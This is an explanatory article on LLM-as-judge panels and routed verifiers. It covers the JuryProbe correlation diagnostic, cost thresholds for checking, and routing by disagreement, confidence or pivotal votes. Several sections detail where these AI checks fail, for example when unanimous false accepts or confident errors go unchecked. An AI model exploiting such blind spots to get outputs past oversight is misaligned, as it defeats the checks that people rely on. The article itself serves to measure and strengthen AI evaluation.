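# Routing language-model outputs to judge panels and verifiers, and the risk of shared blind spots

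## Judges, verifiers and the errors that matter

Companies and researchers increasingly use language models to check the work of other language models. The checking model, called a judge, reads an output (such as an answer, a piece of code or a log of an AI agent's steps) and returns a verdict, usually accept or reject. Under a routed policy, a cheap panel of judges votes on each output, and a rule sends selected outputs to a more expensive verifier, which compares them with evidence. This saves money because the verifier checks only some of the outputs. The policy works only if the verifier tends to catch what the panel misses, and research from 2025 and 2026 gives reasons to doubt that this happens automatically.

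The main argument for using models as judges is that there is more output than experts can review. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (Ullah and Serwadda, 2026) describes software teams that ship many small changes while expert reviewers are scarce and review queues cause delays. The same pressure exists in medicine, where mistakes can injure people. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) studies agents that retrieve laboratory results and place medication orders in health records. It notes that evaluating these agents at scale increasingly relies on a second model, which reads the agent's steps and decides whether they were correct and safe. Some developers also train agents on these verdicts, which can pass the judge's mistakes on to the agent.

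Pipelines rarely use a judge alone. *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels* (Zhu, Xie and Rao, 2026) describes a realistic pipeline that may contain a general-purpose judge, a judge with a scoring rubric, a reward model (a model trained to score outputs by preference or quality), a safety classifier and a deterministic verifier such as a set of software tests.

### Panels and how they vote

In a judge panel, several language models each give a verdict on the same output, and a voting rule combines the verdicts. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) proposed replacing the usual single large judge, GPT-4, with a panel of three smaller models from different families. Across six datasets, the panel matched human ratings more closely overall than GPT-4 did, and it cost less than a seventh as much.

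Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 holds that if every voter does better than chance and all vote independently, the accuracy of the majority approaches certainty as the jury grows. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, traces the appeal of model panels to this theorem, but finds that the judges are so far from independent that nine carry about as much information as two independent ones.

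Under a majority rule, a panel of three judges accepts an output when at least two of them accept it. Under a unanimity rule, all three must accept it, so any judge can veto it. Nie, Ye and colleagues call this rule pessimistic voting in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026). Its optimistic counterpart rejects an output only when every judgment is a rejection.

If judges' errors are independent, requiring unanimity instead of a majority makes acceptance much stronger evidence that an output is correct. Suppose each of three judges accepts 90% of correct outputs and 30% of wrong ones. A majority rule then accepts 97.2% of correct outputs and 21.6% of wrong ones, while unanimity accepts 72.9% and 2.7%. Unanimity therefore accepts a quarter fewer correct outputs and only an eighth as many wrong ones. A correct output is 4.5 times as likely as a wrong one to pass by majority,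 and 27 times as likely to pass unanimously.

Real panels can benefit much less from a stricter vote. *JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026), a peer-reviewed study of when to distrust a panel's agreement, tested three small open models on factual claims, half of them with a number altered to make them false. The majority rule accepted 58.1% of the true claims and 42.7% of the false ones, while unanimity accepted 27.3% and 20.1%. A true claim was roughly 1.36 times as likely as a false one to pass under either rule, so requiring unanimity cut acceptances by about half without making them more trustworthy.

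Unanimity does not always have this effect. In a preprint, Ullah and Serwadda formed every possible unanimous committee from six open models and had each committee review 492 SQL database queries. Single judges were erratic, and some accepted over 60% of the wrong queries. The best pairs and trios separated right from wrong queries slightly better than the best single judge. Committees of four and five accepted few wrong queries but also fewer correct ones. Among committees of the same size, those with weaker members tended to rank near the bottom.

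### Judging with and without evidence

One of Zhou and Lin's false claims is that the film *Pacific Rim* came out on July 14, 2013. The correct date is July 12. In reference-free judging, the judge receives only the claim, with no outside evidence, and has to rely on what it learned in training. A model that has retained only "July 2013" can't tell the wrong date from the right one. All three models on the panel accepted the claim.

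Zhou and Lin then gave the same three models a trusted sentence with the correct date and asked whether the claim was consistent with it. All three rejected the claim. The added sentence made the panel a grounded verifier, which compares the output with evidence outside the judge. The improvement came entirely from changing the task from recalling a date to comparing two given dates.

The evidence can also come from running code. Ullah and Serwadda checked SQL queries for correctness without using a language model. They ran each query on ten separately generated databases and counted it as correct only if its results matched those of a human-written query on all ten.

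Evidence can also be a record of what happened. Ghafouri took agent runs that had passed two automatic checks, planted a single clinical error in a copy of each, and showed both versions separately to six open-weight judges. Her measure is the share of faulty runs a judge flags minus the share of correct versions it flags, so a judge that flags everything scores zero. One planted error deletes a laboratory check that should precede a medication order but leaves the agent's final answer unchanged. On errors that don't change the final answer, judges that saw only that answer scored −0.01, effectively zero, because the two versions looked identical to them. Adding the agent's actions raised the score to 0.46, and also adding the actual responses from the health record raised it to 0.81.

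Grounding makes a judge depend on its evidence, which can be incomplete. According to *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), judges without a reference answer tend to give wrong answers too much credit, while judges that rely on a reference alone mark down correct answers that it omits. Averaging over several judges with the same reference does not correct the second error, since they all share its gaps.

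### False accepts and false rejects

A check that returns accept or reject can let through a wrong or unsafe output (a false accept) or block a correct or safe one (a false reject).

Safety researchers usually worry more about false accepts than false rejects. If a panel rejects a good SQL query, a person reviews it and some time is lost. Ullah and Serwadda point out that a bad query the panel accepts can silently corrupt an analysis or a later decision, and nobody has a reason to check it again. In Ghafouri's clinical setting, the accepted error might be a medication dose ten times too high.

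Fearing false accepts is still not a licence to ignore the other side. In Ghafouri's tests, judges that saw the agent's actions but not the record's responses missed none of the errors in the highest harm class, and they also flagged between 39% and 44% of the correct runs. With the responses in view, they missed between 3% and 8% of those gravest errors and flagged only 6% to 8% of the correct runs. A hospital that looked at misses alone would prefer the first arrangement, and its staff would soon learn to ignore the alarms. (The benchmark contains only twelve errors of the highest class, so the difference in misses rests on a handful of verdicts.)

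The order of fears can also reverse. Nie and colleagues consider AI-generated solutions to hard research problems, where valid solutions are rare and an expert reads everything the verifier passes. A false accept then costs some of the expert's time, and a false reject may throw away a discovery. They therefore cap the share of valid solutions wrongly rejected and, within that cap, reject as many invalid ones as possible. If *p* is the share of candidates that are valid, *r* the share of invalid candidates rejected and *m* the share of valid ones wrongly rejected, the expert must read on average

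1 + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*) / (*p*(1 − *m*))

candidates for each valid solution that survives. With one candidate in twenty valid and *m* held at 5%, rejecting 70% of the invalid candidates means seven readings per valid solution, and rejecting 90% means three. Without any filter it would be twenty. The worse error, in other words, depends on whether "accept" means "act on this" or "show this to a person".

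"False negative" has opposite meanings in two of the original papers. Zhou and Lin treat the judge as a detector of corrupted claims, so a false negative is a corrupted claim that the judge missed. Nie and colleagues treat valid solutions as the positives, so a false negative is a valid solution that the verifier rejected.

| Work | Wrong output accepted | Correct output rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and Lin | "false negative" | complement of the "true accept" rate |
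| Ullah and Serwadda | "false positive" | "false reject" |
| Ghafouri | "miss"; "critical miss" in the highest harm class | "false alarm" |
| Nie and colleagues | complement of the "true negative" rate | "false negative" |

"Policy" is similarly ambiguous. Zhu and colleagues use it to mean a calling rule, which determines which judges run on a given example. In content moderation and AI safety, a policy is often a written document that lists what a system must not produce. The models in OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) read a developer's policy document when they run and classify messages against it. In reinforcement learning, the policy is the model being trained, because it determines which action to take in each situation. A routed policy is a calling rule that also specifies how the verifier's verdict changes the decision. The governed model is the model whose outputs the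 routed policy accepts or rejects, whether or not anyone is still training it.

### Which components can fail together

A shared blind spot is a kind of fault that two components both miss more often than they would if their misses were independent. Three pairs of components in a routed policy can have one.

Judges can share blind spots. The panel then reaches a false consensus, in which every judge accepts the same wrong output, as with the film date.

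The panel and the verifier can share blind spots. When they do, an output that the panel misjudged goes on to the verifier, which misjudges it too, and the operator pays for a second check that mostly repeats the first. Zhou and Lin's grounded verifier used the same three models as their panel, so any independence it had came from the trusted text.

The verifier can also share blind spots with the governed model. If the model learned the wrong release date from a web page and the verifier retrieves that page as evidence, the verifier will find no error. A similar problem appears when a model judges its own work. In Ullah and Serwadda's tests, CodeLlama 34B accepted its own correct and incorrect queries at about the same rate, so its verdicts on them were useless. The strongest models in the study judged their own queries well, so a shared origin does not prove that blind spots overlap, but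 it is a reason to measure whether they do.

The usual measure of overlap is the phi coefficient, which is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to yes-or-no data. Take 100 wrong outputs and two judges that each miss 20 of them. If the judges err independently, the second should miss 20% of the 20 outputs that the first missed, which gives 4 shared misses. Suppose the count is actually 12. Phi takes the excess of the observed shared rate over the expected one and divides it by the spread of each judge's errors:

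φ = (0.12 − 0.04) / √(0.2 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.08 / 0.16 = 0.5

Four shared misses would give a phi of 0, and twenty would give 1. The false-consensus lift is the number of observed shared misses divided by the number expected, here 12 / 4 = 3.

Lift can rise while phi stays the same and the absolute risk falls. If each judge missed only 2% of wrong outputs and phi were still 0.5, both would miss about 1% together, against an expected 0.04% if their errors were independent, a lift of about 25. Phi can also be well below 1 when one judge adds nothing to the other, because it depends on how much their miss rates differ. If one judge misses 20 of 100 wrong outputs and another misses 5 of those same 20, phi is only about 0.46, even though the weaker judge catches nothing that the stronger one misses.

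Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, report an average phi-type correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges, and Kohli reports 0.39 for nine judges on one dataset. Such figures are not strictly comparable across papers. Kohli counts every disagreement with the human majority label as an error, while Zhou and Lin compute phi over false claims only, so the only errors they count are false accepts.

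The worked example also applies to a panel and a verifier. Suppose the first judge is the panel, the second is the verifier, and every output the panel accepts goes to the verifier. Tested alone on all 100 wrong outputs, the verifier misses 20%. But the only wrong outputs that reach it are the 20 the panel missed, and it misses 12 of those, or 60%. An operator who relied on the verifier's overall miss rate would expect 4 false accepts and get 12.

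## How a routed policy decides what to accept

A routed policy can accept an output on the panel's vote, reject it on the panel's vote, or send it to the verifier and follow the verifier's verdict. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in the preprint *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, work out which option is best when the cheap check (here, the panel) gives each output a score *w* between 0 and 1. They assume the score is calibrated, meaning that, for example, 70% of outputs with a score of 0.7 are correct.

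Suppose a verifier check counts as a loss of 1, a false reject as 2 and a false accept as 10. For an output with a calibrated score of *w*, the expected loss is then 10(1 − *w*) from accepting it, 2*w* from rejecting it and 1 from checking it. The policy with the lowest expected loss rejects outputs that score below 0.5, accepts those above 0.9 and checks the rest. Different losses would move the thresholds, but Kiyani and colleagues prove that some pair of thresholds is always optimal when the score is calibrated.

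Calibration alone doesn't save many checks, because a calibrated score can still be near 50% most of the time. The panel that Zhou and Lin tested on altered numbers has this weakness. If half of the incoming claims are true, a claim is 58% likely to be true whether exactly two or all three of the judges accept it, and a claim the panel rejects is 42% likely to be true. With the costs above, the best policy is to let the rejections stand and check every acceptance, including the unanimous ones.

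JuryProbe, which Zhou and Lin published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, reaches the same policy for this panel without estimating how likely each claim is to be true. It tests the panel once on claims with known answers and uses the result to decide whether the panel's acceptances need checking.

### Testing the panel on a probe

Zhou and Lin took true claims from FEVER, a public dataset of factual claims with evidence, and made false versions of them. In the Number family, they changed years, counts or quantities. In the Entity family, they replaced a name with a plausible alternative. For example, one altered claim falsely said that Elton John had received an honour that went to Bruce Springsteen. Each family has 300 true and 300 false claims. The judges were Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and Gemma-3-12B-IT, and each had to answer with one word, "true" or "false".

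They split each family at random into two halves of 150 true and 150 false claims. The first half was the calibration probe and the second stood in for deployment. They repeated this with ten random splits.

The probe uses only the false claims. For each pair of judges, JuryProbe computes the phi coefficient between their misses, and it then averages the three pairs:

ρ = (φ₁₂ + φ₁₃ + φ₂₃) / 3

For three judges, the false-consensus lift is the share of false claims that all of them accepted, *q*, divided by the product of their separate miss rates:

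*L* = *q* / (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃)

Suppose three judges miss 40%, 50% and a third of 150 false claims, respectively. If their errors are independent, about 6.7% of the claims, or ten, should get past all three. If 26 do, the lift is 26/10, or 2.6.

A permutation test then estimates how easily chance could produce that many shared misses. It shuffles each judge's misses across the claims, separately for each judge. Every judge keeps the same number of misses, but any tendency to miss the same claims disappears. JuryProbe does this 3,000 times and counts the shuffles, *b*, in which unanimous misses are at least as common as in the real data. The p-value is

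*p* = (*b* + 1) / (3,000 + 1)

The added ones keep the p-value above zero. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) explains that a test using every possible arrangement could never return zero, and that using only some of them can't justify a stronger result. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) gives conditions under which the formula is exact. If none of the 3,000 shuffles produces as many as the 26 shared misses in the example, *p* is about 0.0003.

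JuryProbe flags the panel as high-risk if all three conditions hold:

ρ > 0.15, *L* > 1.5 and *p* < 0.05

Zhou and Lin chose these constants after seeing early results from the Number family and froze them on 9 June 2026, before the held-out tests. Entity is therefore a fairer test of the rule than Number, where they tuned it. The exact values matter little for these two families. The rule flagged the panel in all ten splits of both with correlation thresholds anywhere from 0.10 to 0.25 and lift thresholds from 1.25 to 2.00, though the splits reshuffle the same 600 claims and so are far from independent experiments. No theory links the constants to an error rate, so an operator who wants at most 1% false accepts can't work out which thresholds to use.

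### What the flag leaves out

The rule depends on whether judges fail together and does not account for how often they fail. If three judges each missed 60% of false claims, independently of one another, their correlation would be 0 and their lift would be 1, so JuryProbe would not flag them. Yet a majority of them would accept about 65% of false claims.

The rule can also raise a flag when the panel rarely accepts false claims. On CREAK, a benchmark of commonsense claims, the panel accepted only 2.9% of the false claims, yet the rule flagged it in eight of ten splits. When judges rarely err, the expected number of unanimous misses is so close to zero that a single miss can satisfy two of the three conditions. In Attribute, an additional family, one unanimous miss among 296 false claims produced a lift of about 55 and a p-value of 0.018.

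Even in the Number family, shared blind spots explain only a small part of the panel's false accepts. All three judges accepted the same 19.3% of false claims, which is 2.69 times the product of their miss rates. That product is therefore about 7%. Three independent judges with the same product would accept at least 37% of false claims by majority, with the minimum occurring when each judge misses about 42%. The real panel accepted 42.7%, so most of these errors would remain if the judges erred independently, because each judge is poor at recalling numbers.

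Correlation between judges matters much more for unanimous verdicts, which were wrong 19% of the time but would have been wrong about 7% of the time if the judges had been independent. An operator should therefore check the miss rates from the probe as well as the flag. The labelled claims already supply both.

### What happens to the claims

If the panel is not flagged, its majority decides. If it is flagged, the majority's rejections stand, and every claim it accepts goes to the verifier. The verifier is the same three models, now given a trusted reference sentence, and their majority verdict is final.

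In the Number family, the panel accepts about 64 of the 150 false claims in a deployment half and about 87 of the 150 true ones. The verifier checks these 151 or so claims with three calls each, for a total of about 454 grounded calls. Checking all 300 claims would take 900. The verifier rejects all 64 false claims and passes all 87 true ones. The Entity panel makes fewer mistakes, accepting about 18 false and 96 true claims, so fewer claims go to the verifier.

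| Family | Policy | False claims accepted | True claims accepted | Claims needing a reference | Grounded calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | Panel alone | 42.7% | 58.1% | 0 | 0 |
| Number | JuryProbe | 0% | 58.1% | 151 | 454 |
| Number | Verify everything | 0% | 100% | 300 | 900 |
| Entity | Panel alone | 11.9% | 63.9% | 0 | 0 |
| Entity | JuryProbe | 0% | 63.9% | 114 | 341 |
| Entity | Verify everything | 0% | 100% | 300 | 900 |

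Routing cuts grounded calls by 50% for Number claims and 62% for Entity claims, but these figures leave out the panel's calls. The panel makes 900 calls before the verifier starts, so routing Number claims takes about 1,350 model calls, more than verifying every claim without the panel. The extra calls matter little here because each costs about four millionths of a dollar. The useful saving is in references, since someone has to find a trustworthy source for 151 Number claims instead of 300.

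Routing also leaves every false rejection in place. The Number panel rejects about 63 true claims in each half. The verifier would have passed all of them, but they never reach it. But adding the verifier can never raise the share of false claims accepted, because it can only overturn acceptances.

The zeros in the table are a best case, because each false claim differs from its reference sentence by only one number or name. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) reports results on claims from 11 datasets that are more varied. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 14.14% of the claims that the supplied evidence did not support, at a cost of $8.93 per 1,000 claims. Do Rosario and Atef work for the software vendor CustomGPT.ai.

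### What the diagnostic contributes

Once a panel is flagged, JuryProbe verifies everything the panel accepts, just as a much simpler policy does. Zhou and Lin ran both policies on 34 flagged splits, and every reported figure matched. The fall in false accepts from 42.7% to zero therefore comes from checking acceptances against references. The correlation, the lift and the permutation test only determine whether that checking happens.

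They also decide it for the whole panel at once, which can waste references. If half of the Entity claims are true, a claim that all three judges accept is about 92% likely to be true. At the costs assumed earlier, Kiyani and colleagues' rule would accept that claim without a check, because the expected damage, 10 × 0.08, is less than the cost of checking. JuryProbe sends it to the verifier anyway. The average lift on the probe was 11.4 for Entity and 2.6 for Number, even though unanimous acceptance is far less reliable for Number.

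An operator might still prefer JuryProbe's cruder rule. A score needs enough labelled data to estimate how reliable each kind of vote is, and that reliability changes with the proportion of false claims in the stream. Correlation and lift use only false claims, so that proportion doesn't affect them.

### When the rule stands down

The diagnostic can save references only when it finds no high risk and the policy relies on the panel alone. To test this, Zhou and Lin added one of 40 numerical contradictions, such as years in an impossible order or faulty arithmetic, to each of a set of true claims. A judge can spot these contradictions without remembering any facts. The average correlation between the judges' misses was only 0.082, and JuryProbe relied on the panel alone in all ten splits.

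Standing down avoided using about 85 references for every 300 claims, or 28%, compared with verifying every acceptance. It accepted 1.3% of false claims instead of 0.9%, but this difference rests on one or two claims, since only four distinct false claims got past the panel in any of the ten splits. Verifying everything would have been worse than trusting the panel. It accepted 13.8% of the false claims because the references did not mention the appended contradictions, and the verifier often found nothing inconsistent.

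This is weak evidence for the diagnostic's only distinctive function. The family was designed so that the judges would have no shared factual blind spot, and no natural dataset gave a comparable result. The rule flagged the panel in every split of SciFact, a benchmark of scientific claims, and in all but two splits of CREAK. Zhou and Lin say they have not established when a panel's agreement on natural claims is safe to trust.

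The probe needs 300 labelled claims, and labelling a claim probably takes at least as much work as finding a reference for it. If the two take equal work, and standing down saves 85 references per 300 claims, the policy must process about 1,060 claims before the savings make up for the labelling. When the probe flags the panel, the labelling saves nothing, because verifying every acceptance without a probe would have given the same result. The probe is therefore worth running on long streams of claims for which the operator already suspects that the panel is reliable.

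Near the threshold, the decision depends on which claims are in the probe. JuryProbe flagged the Attribute panel in eight splits but not in the other two, where the measured correlations were 0.083 and 0.119. In those two splits, the panel accepted 4.7% and 4.0% of the false claims. Verifying its acceptances would have reduced these rates to at most 1.3% and 0.7%, using 127 and 117 references.

Skipping the verifier on accepted outputs also means that nobody learns whether the panel has become less reliable. Kiyani and colleagues therefore send a small random share of confident acceptances to the verifier anyway. If one in twenty is checked, each error found counts as twenty, because about nineteen similar ones probably went unchecked. Their policy raises its acceptance threshold when these errors become too frequent. JuryProbe has no such running check and depends on the operator to label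 a fresh probe from time to time.

### When a reference is worth its price

Zhou and Lin compare the policies by assigning a value *v* to each accepted true claim, a cost *c* to each accepted false claim, and a price *r* to each reference. Rejected claims count as zero. The cost of the model calls is small enough to ignore, and so is the cost of the probe if the operator spreads it over enough claims.

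When half of the claims are false, routing Number claims uses 0.496 fewer references per claim than verifying everything but gives up about 0.21 true acceptances, so it is better if *r* is above 0.42*v*. Compared with the panel alone, routing uses 0.504 references per claim and prevents about 0.21 false accepts, so it is better if *r* is below 0.42*c*. For Entity claims, the two limits are 0.29*v* and 0.16*c*.

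Suppose a true acceptance is worth $1 and a false acceptance costs $10. These limits then favour routing Number claims when a reference costs between $0.42 and $4.23, but they leave out the option of rejecting every claim unread, which loses nothing. With that option included, routing is the best policy only when a reference costs between $0.42 and $0.58 for Number claims, or between $0.29 and $0.84 for Entity claims. At $4 per reference, for example, routing Number claims spends about $2 per incoming claim and earns $0.29, which is a smaller loss than the panel alone would make but still worse than rejecting everything.

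The window also depends on how common false claims are. If only 5% of Number claims are false and the panel's error rates stay the same, the panel accepts about 21 false claims and 552 true ones out of 1,000. The verifier then needs 573 references to catch 21 errors, or 27 per error, compared with fewer than three in the experiment. Routing beats both verifying everything and rejecting everything only if a reference costs between 93 and 96 cents. At those prices, it beats the panel alone only if a false accept costs at least $25.

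This panel wrongly rejects 42% of true claims, and the resulting loss grows as true claims make up more of the stream. Routing would be attractive over a wider range of prices if the panel rejected fewer true claims. In deployment, the panel's false rejections can therefore matter as much as its shared blind spots.

Abstaining on the self-contradictory claims is an easier decision. It is better than verifying every acceptance unless a reference costs less than about 0.6% of the cost of a false accept (6 cents in the example).

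### The argument for trusting a routed output

A low rate of false accepts under a routed policy depends on four premises:

1. The panel stops many faults.
2. The faults it misses are among the outputs that the policy sends to the verifier.
3. The verifier misses those faults no more often than it misses other faults.
4. The rates measured on the probe hold in use.

Let *a* be the share of wrong outputs that the panel accepts, *s* the share of those that the policy sends on, and *m*′ the share of the wrong outputs sent on that the verifier misses. The overall share of wrong outputs accepted is

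*a* × [(1 − *s*) + *s* × *m*′]

The second premise sets *s* to 1. Under the third, *m*′ is no larger than *m*, the verifier's miss rate on all wrong outputs. The result is then at most *a* × *m*. If the panel accepts 40% of wrong outputs and the verifier misses 10%, the policy accepts at most 4% of wrong outputs.

Zhou and Lin's results bear directly on the first premise. Their panel stopped 57% of the false Number claims and 88% of the false Entity claims. But a panel that rejected everything would stop every fault, so a panel can satisfy this premise and still be useless.

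A flagged JuryProbe panel meets the second premise automatically, because the policy sends on everything the panel accepts. A policy that sends fewer outputs can quickly lose this protection. If it sends only half of the wrong outputs the panel accepted, the share getting through in the example rises from 4% to 22%. Routing by disagreement sends only the claims on which the judges differ, so every unanimous false accept goes unchecked. When JuryProbe stands down, it sends nothing, and protection depends on the panel alone.

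The third premise lets the operator multiply the two miss rates. A close parallel in medical statistics is the "AND" rule, which counts a patient as ill only if two tests are both positive. An acceptance in a routed policy corresponds to a positive test. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* notes that the accuracy of two tests used in sequence depends directly on how the second behaves given the result of the first.

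If the third premise fails completely, the panel also missed every fault that the verifier misses. In the example, the panel misses 40% of all wrong outputs and the verifier misses 10%, so the verifier would miss a quarter of the wrong outputs it receives. The policy would then accept 10% of all wrong outputs, the same share as if the verifier had checked everything alone. Overlap can't make the policy less safe than the verifier alone, but it can make an estimate of 4% far too low.

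JuryProbe's flag doesn't test this premise, because it measures whether the judges fail together when they have no references, and the verifier takes no part in the probe. Kiyani and colleagues define a correct output as one that the verifier accepts, so the verifier never makes a mistake by definition, and the guarantees they prove don't test the premise either.

A failure of the fourth premise has no comparable ceiling. If the faults in deployment are harder to detect than those on the probe, the panel and the verifier can both get worse at the same time. Even if both keep their error rates, an accepted output is more likely to be wrong when more of the incoming outputs are wrong. Suppose the policy accepts 4% of wrong outputs and 58% of correct ones. If 5% of incoming outputs are wrong, about one accepted output in 280 is wrong, compared with about one in 16 if half of incoming outputs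 are wrong.

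## Which outputs to send to the verifier

The second premise is that the outputs the policy sends to the verifier include the faulty ones the panel misses. Once JuryProbe has flagged a panel, it meets this premise by sending the verifier every claim the panel accepts. Other routing rules send fewer outputs, or different ones. A useful measure for comparing them is *s*, the share of the panel's false accepts that reach the verifier.

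### Split votes

Disagreement routing sends only split votes to the verifier, so every false consensus goes unchecked.

Zhou and Lin tested this rule with the same judges and references they used for JuryProbe. They also tested random routing, which sent the verifier as many claims as JuryProbe did.

| Family | Claims sent to the verifier | *s* | False claims accepted | True claims accepted | References per 300 claims |
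|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | Split votes | 53% | 20.1% | 76.2% | 140 |
| Number | Random | 50% | 21.2% | 79.2% | 151 |
| Number | All acceptances | 100% | 0% | 58.1% | 151 |
| Entity | Split votes | 71% | 3.5% | 84.1% | 102 |
| Entity | Random | 38% | 7.4% | 77.6% | 114 |
| Entity | All acceptances | 100% | 0% | 63.9% | 114 |

On Number claims, disagreement among the judges was barely better than chance at identifying the panel's false accepts. The verifier caught every false claim it received, and the remaining 20.1% were those all three judges had accepted.

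Counting only false accepts understates the value of disagreement routing, which also sends the verifier claims that the panel rejected by two votes to one. The verifier can then accept true claims that JuryProbe would leave rejected. Suppose again that a check adds 1 to the loss, a false reject adds 2 and a false accept adds 10. On Number claims, disagreement routing then has an average loss of 1.71 per claim, against 0.92 for checking every acceptance. On Entity claims it does slightly better than checking every acceptance, with a loss of 0.67 against 0.74, because unanimous acceptances in that family are rarely wrong.

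Larger judges do not remove the problem. On 190 false scientific claims from SciFact, the panel of small models accepted 40, including ten unanimously. A panel of larger models (Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen-2.5-72B and Gemma-2-27B) accepted 44, including 21 unanimously. Disagreement routing would have missed a quarter of the small panel's false accepts and nearly half of the larger panel's.

### Low confidence

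Confidence routing escalates cases in which a judge has low confidence in its own verdict. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024), a peer-reviewed paper, applies it to judges that choose the better of two answers. A cheap model judges first. If its confidence is below a threshold, the case goes to a stronger model. If the last model's confidence is also too low, the system gives no verdict.

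One way to measure a judge's confidence is to show it five examples of human preferences and ask it to predict the next preference. Repeating this with five sets of examples, each standing in for a different annotator, and averaging the predicted probabilities gives the confidence estimate. Confidence is low when the simulated annotators disagree.

They then set the threshold using a few hundred comparisons that people have labelled. They start with a threshold so high that only the judge's most confident verdicts count, and lower it in steps. At each step, they calculate the highest true disagreement rate that is compatible with the disagreements they have counted. They stop before this upper bound exceeds the rate the operator allows.

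Suppose the operator allows 10% disagreement and accepts a 10% risk that the calibration sample is misleadingly good. If 100 labelled comparisons clear the threshold, the judge may disagree with the human labels on at most five of them. If the true disagreement rate were 10%, there would be five or fewer disagreements 5.8% of the time and six or fewer 11.7% of the time, which is above the accepted 10% risk.

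For a cascade of judges, Jung and colleagues calibrate each judge on the comparisons that earlier judges passed on to it, and divide the 10% risk equally among the judges. The cascade's disagreement rate is a weighted average of the judges' rates, so it stays within the limit if each judge's rate does.

The calibration made a large difference on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes on chatbot answers. With a target of 85% agreement, a cascade of Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 met the target in 91% of 1,000 random splits. It gave a verdict on 63% of the comparisons, and GPT-4 made only 17.5% of those verdicts. Jung and colleagues also tried trusting GPT-4 whenever its stated confidence was at least 85%, and this met the target in 0.1% of splits.

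The guarantee assumes that the labelled examples and the deployed cases come from the same distribution. Jung and colleagues tested a mild violation of this assumption by calibrating on answers from one group of chatbots and judging answers from another. The cascade still met its targets in over 90% of splits, but they did not test it on a kind of fault that was missing from the labelled examples.

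Even when its assumptions hold, the guarantee limits only the average disagreement with human labels over all the verdicts given. It does not bound shared misses, because wrong outputs may be a small part of the total. If the same method were used to accept or reject outputs, and 50 of 1,000 were wrong, a judge that confidently accepted all 1,000 would agree with the human labels 95% of the time. It would meet a 90% target while missing every fault. The guarantee also takes the human majority as the truth, so accepting an output with a fault that most annotators overlook counts as a success.

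An operator could calibrate on wrong outputs alone, but would need many more labels. If 5% of outputs are wrong, 500 labelled examples contain about 25 wrong ones. Even if the judge caught all 25, the same calculation would show only that its miss rate is probably below 9%.

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) uses a similar calibration to decide when a judge should look for evidence. The judge first assesses an answer from memory. If it is unsure, it reads three web search results and tries again. If it is still unsure, it gives no verdict. In one test, Qwen3-8B judged answers to questions from Natural Questions, a public benchmark, with an allowed error rate of 20%. Adding the search raised the share of answers that received a verdict from 7% to 82%.

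Average error rates stayed within the limit in all 32 combinations of judge, answering model and benchmark, but this limit, too, combines both kinds of error. When Badshah and colleagues allowed only 5% errors, no judge gave a verdict on more than 21% of the answers. Another language model, Qwen2.5-7B, labeled the answers' correctness by comparing them with references, so the reported error rates depend on its judgment. The judge also never searches when it is confident and wrong, a gap that matters for the second premise.

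How many faults escape this way depends on the judge and the task. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao et al., 2026) tests JEV, a cheap commercial judge that returns a probability for each possible verdict and no text. The paper's cascade escalates JEV's low-confidence verdicts to GPT-6 Astra. On 1,610 held-out comparisons, the cascade was 0.9 percentage points more accurate than GPT-6 Astra alone and cost 41% as much. Most of JEV's errors on these benchmarks had low confidence, so the cascade escalated them.

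On the 2,332 items where JEV reported full confidence, both judges were right 97.8% of the time, and they were right or wrong together on all but two items. GPT-6 could therefore have corrected at most two of JEV's roughly 50 errors. Some of these may be labelling mistakes. A person reviewed a sample from one of the benchmarks and found that the labels were unsupported for 24 of the 26 answers that both judges had supposedly got wrong. Escalating the confident verdicts to GPT-6 would have wasted money, because a second model judge offers almost no protection against any real errors that remain.

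*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports the same pattern for judges that grade work against a rubric. On six of seven test sets with ordered grades, Jev's errors were more common among its less confident verdicts. But other judges repeated 80.5% to 92.8% of the errors it made with the highest confidence, against a baseline of 33.6% to 63.7%. Because a cascade keeps the confident verdicts, an operator who wants to catch these errors needs a rule that sends some of those verdicts to a verifier, and the verifier needs evidence that the judges lack.

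A judge's confidence can also fail to indicate whether its verdict is right. Li and colleagues had three judges check 200 general responses for unsupported statements without a reference. The judges agreed with the human labels only 53.5% to 56% of the time, yet their average confidence was between 91% and 96%. JEV's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right verdicts from its wrong ones. With a confidence threshold copied from an easier task, most of these verdicts would have been accepted.

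### Pivotal votes

A panel's vote is pivotal if changing one ballot could reverse the decision. In the preprint *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, Shu (2026) proposes calling the verifier only on pivotal votes, a rule known as margin gating. The verifier's verdict then replaces one judge's ballot, and the panel's majority still decides.

Outputs decided by more than one vote can skip the verifier because replacing one judge's ballot cannot reverse the decision. In a panel of seven, an output needs four acceptances. Replacing one ballot changes the number of acceptances by at most one, so it can reverse the decision only if three or four judges accepted. A five-to-two vote becomes four to three at worst, which leaves the decision unchanged. This holds for any panel with an odd number of judges and for any verifier, even a perfect one.

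Panels with an even number of judges are less symmetrical. If six judges vote and a tie means rejection, changing one vote can reverse the outcome of a 3–3 tie or a 4–2 acceptance. It can't reverse a 4–2 rejection, because one more vote to accept only produces a tie.

Shu tested the rule on 3,241 programs that seven models had written for 463 short Python problems. Seven other models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, judged each program without running it. The verifier ran the first fifth of the available tests, and the full set of tests determined whether the program was correct. The panel split 4–3 on 525 programs (16.2%). It was wrong on 38% of these and 14% of the rest.

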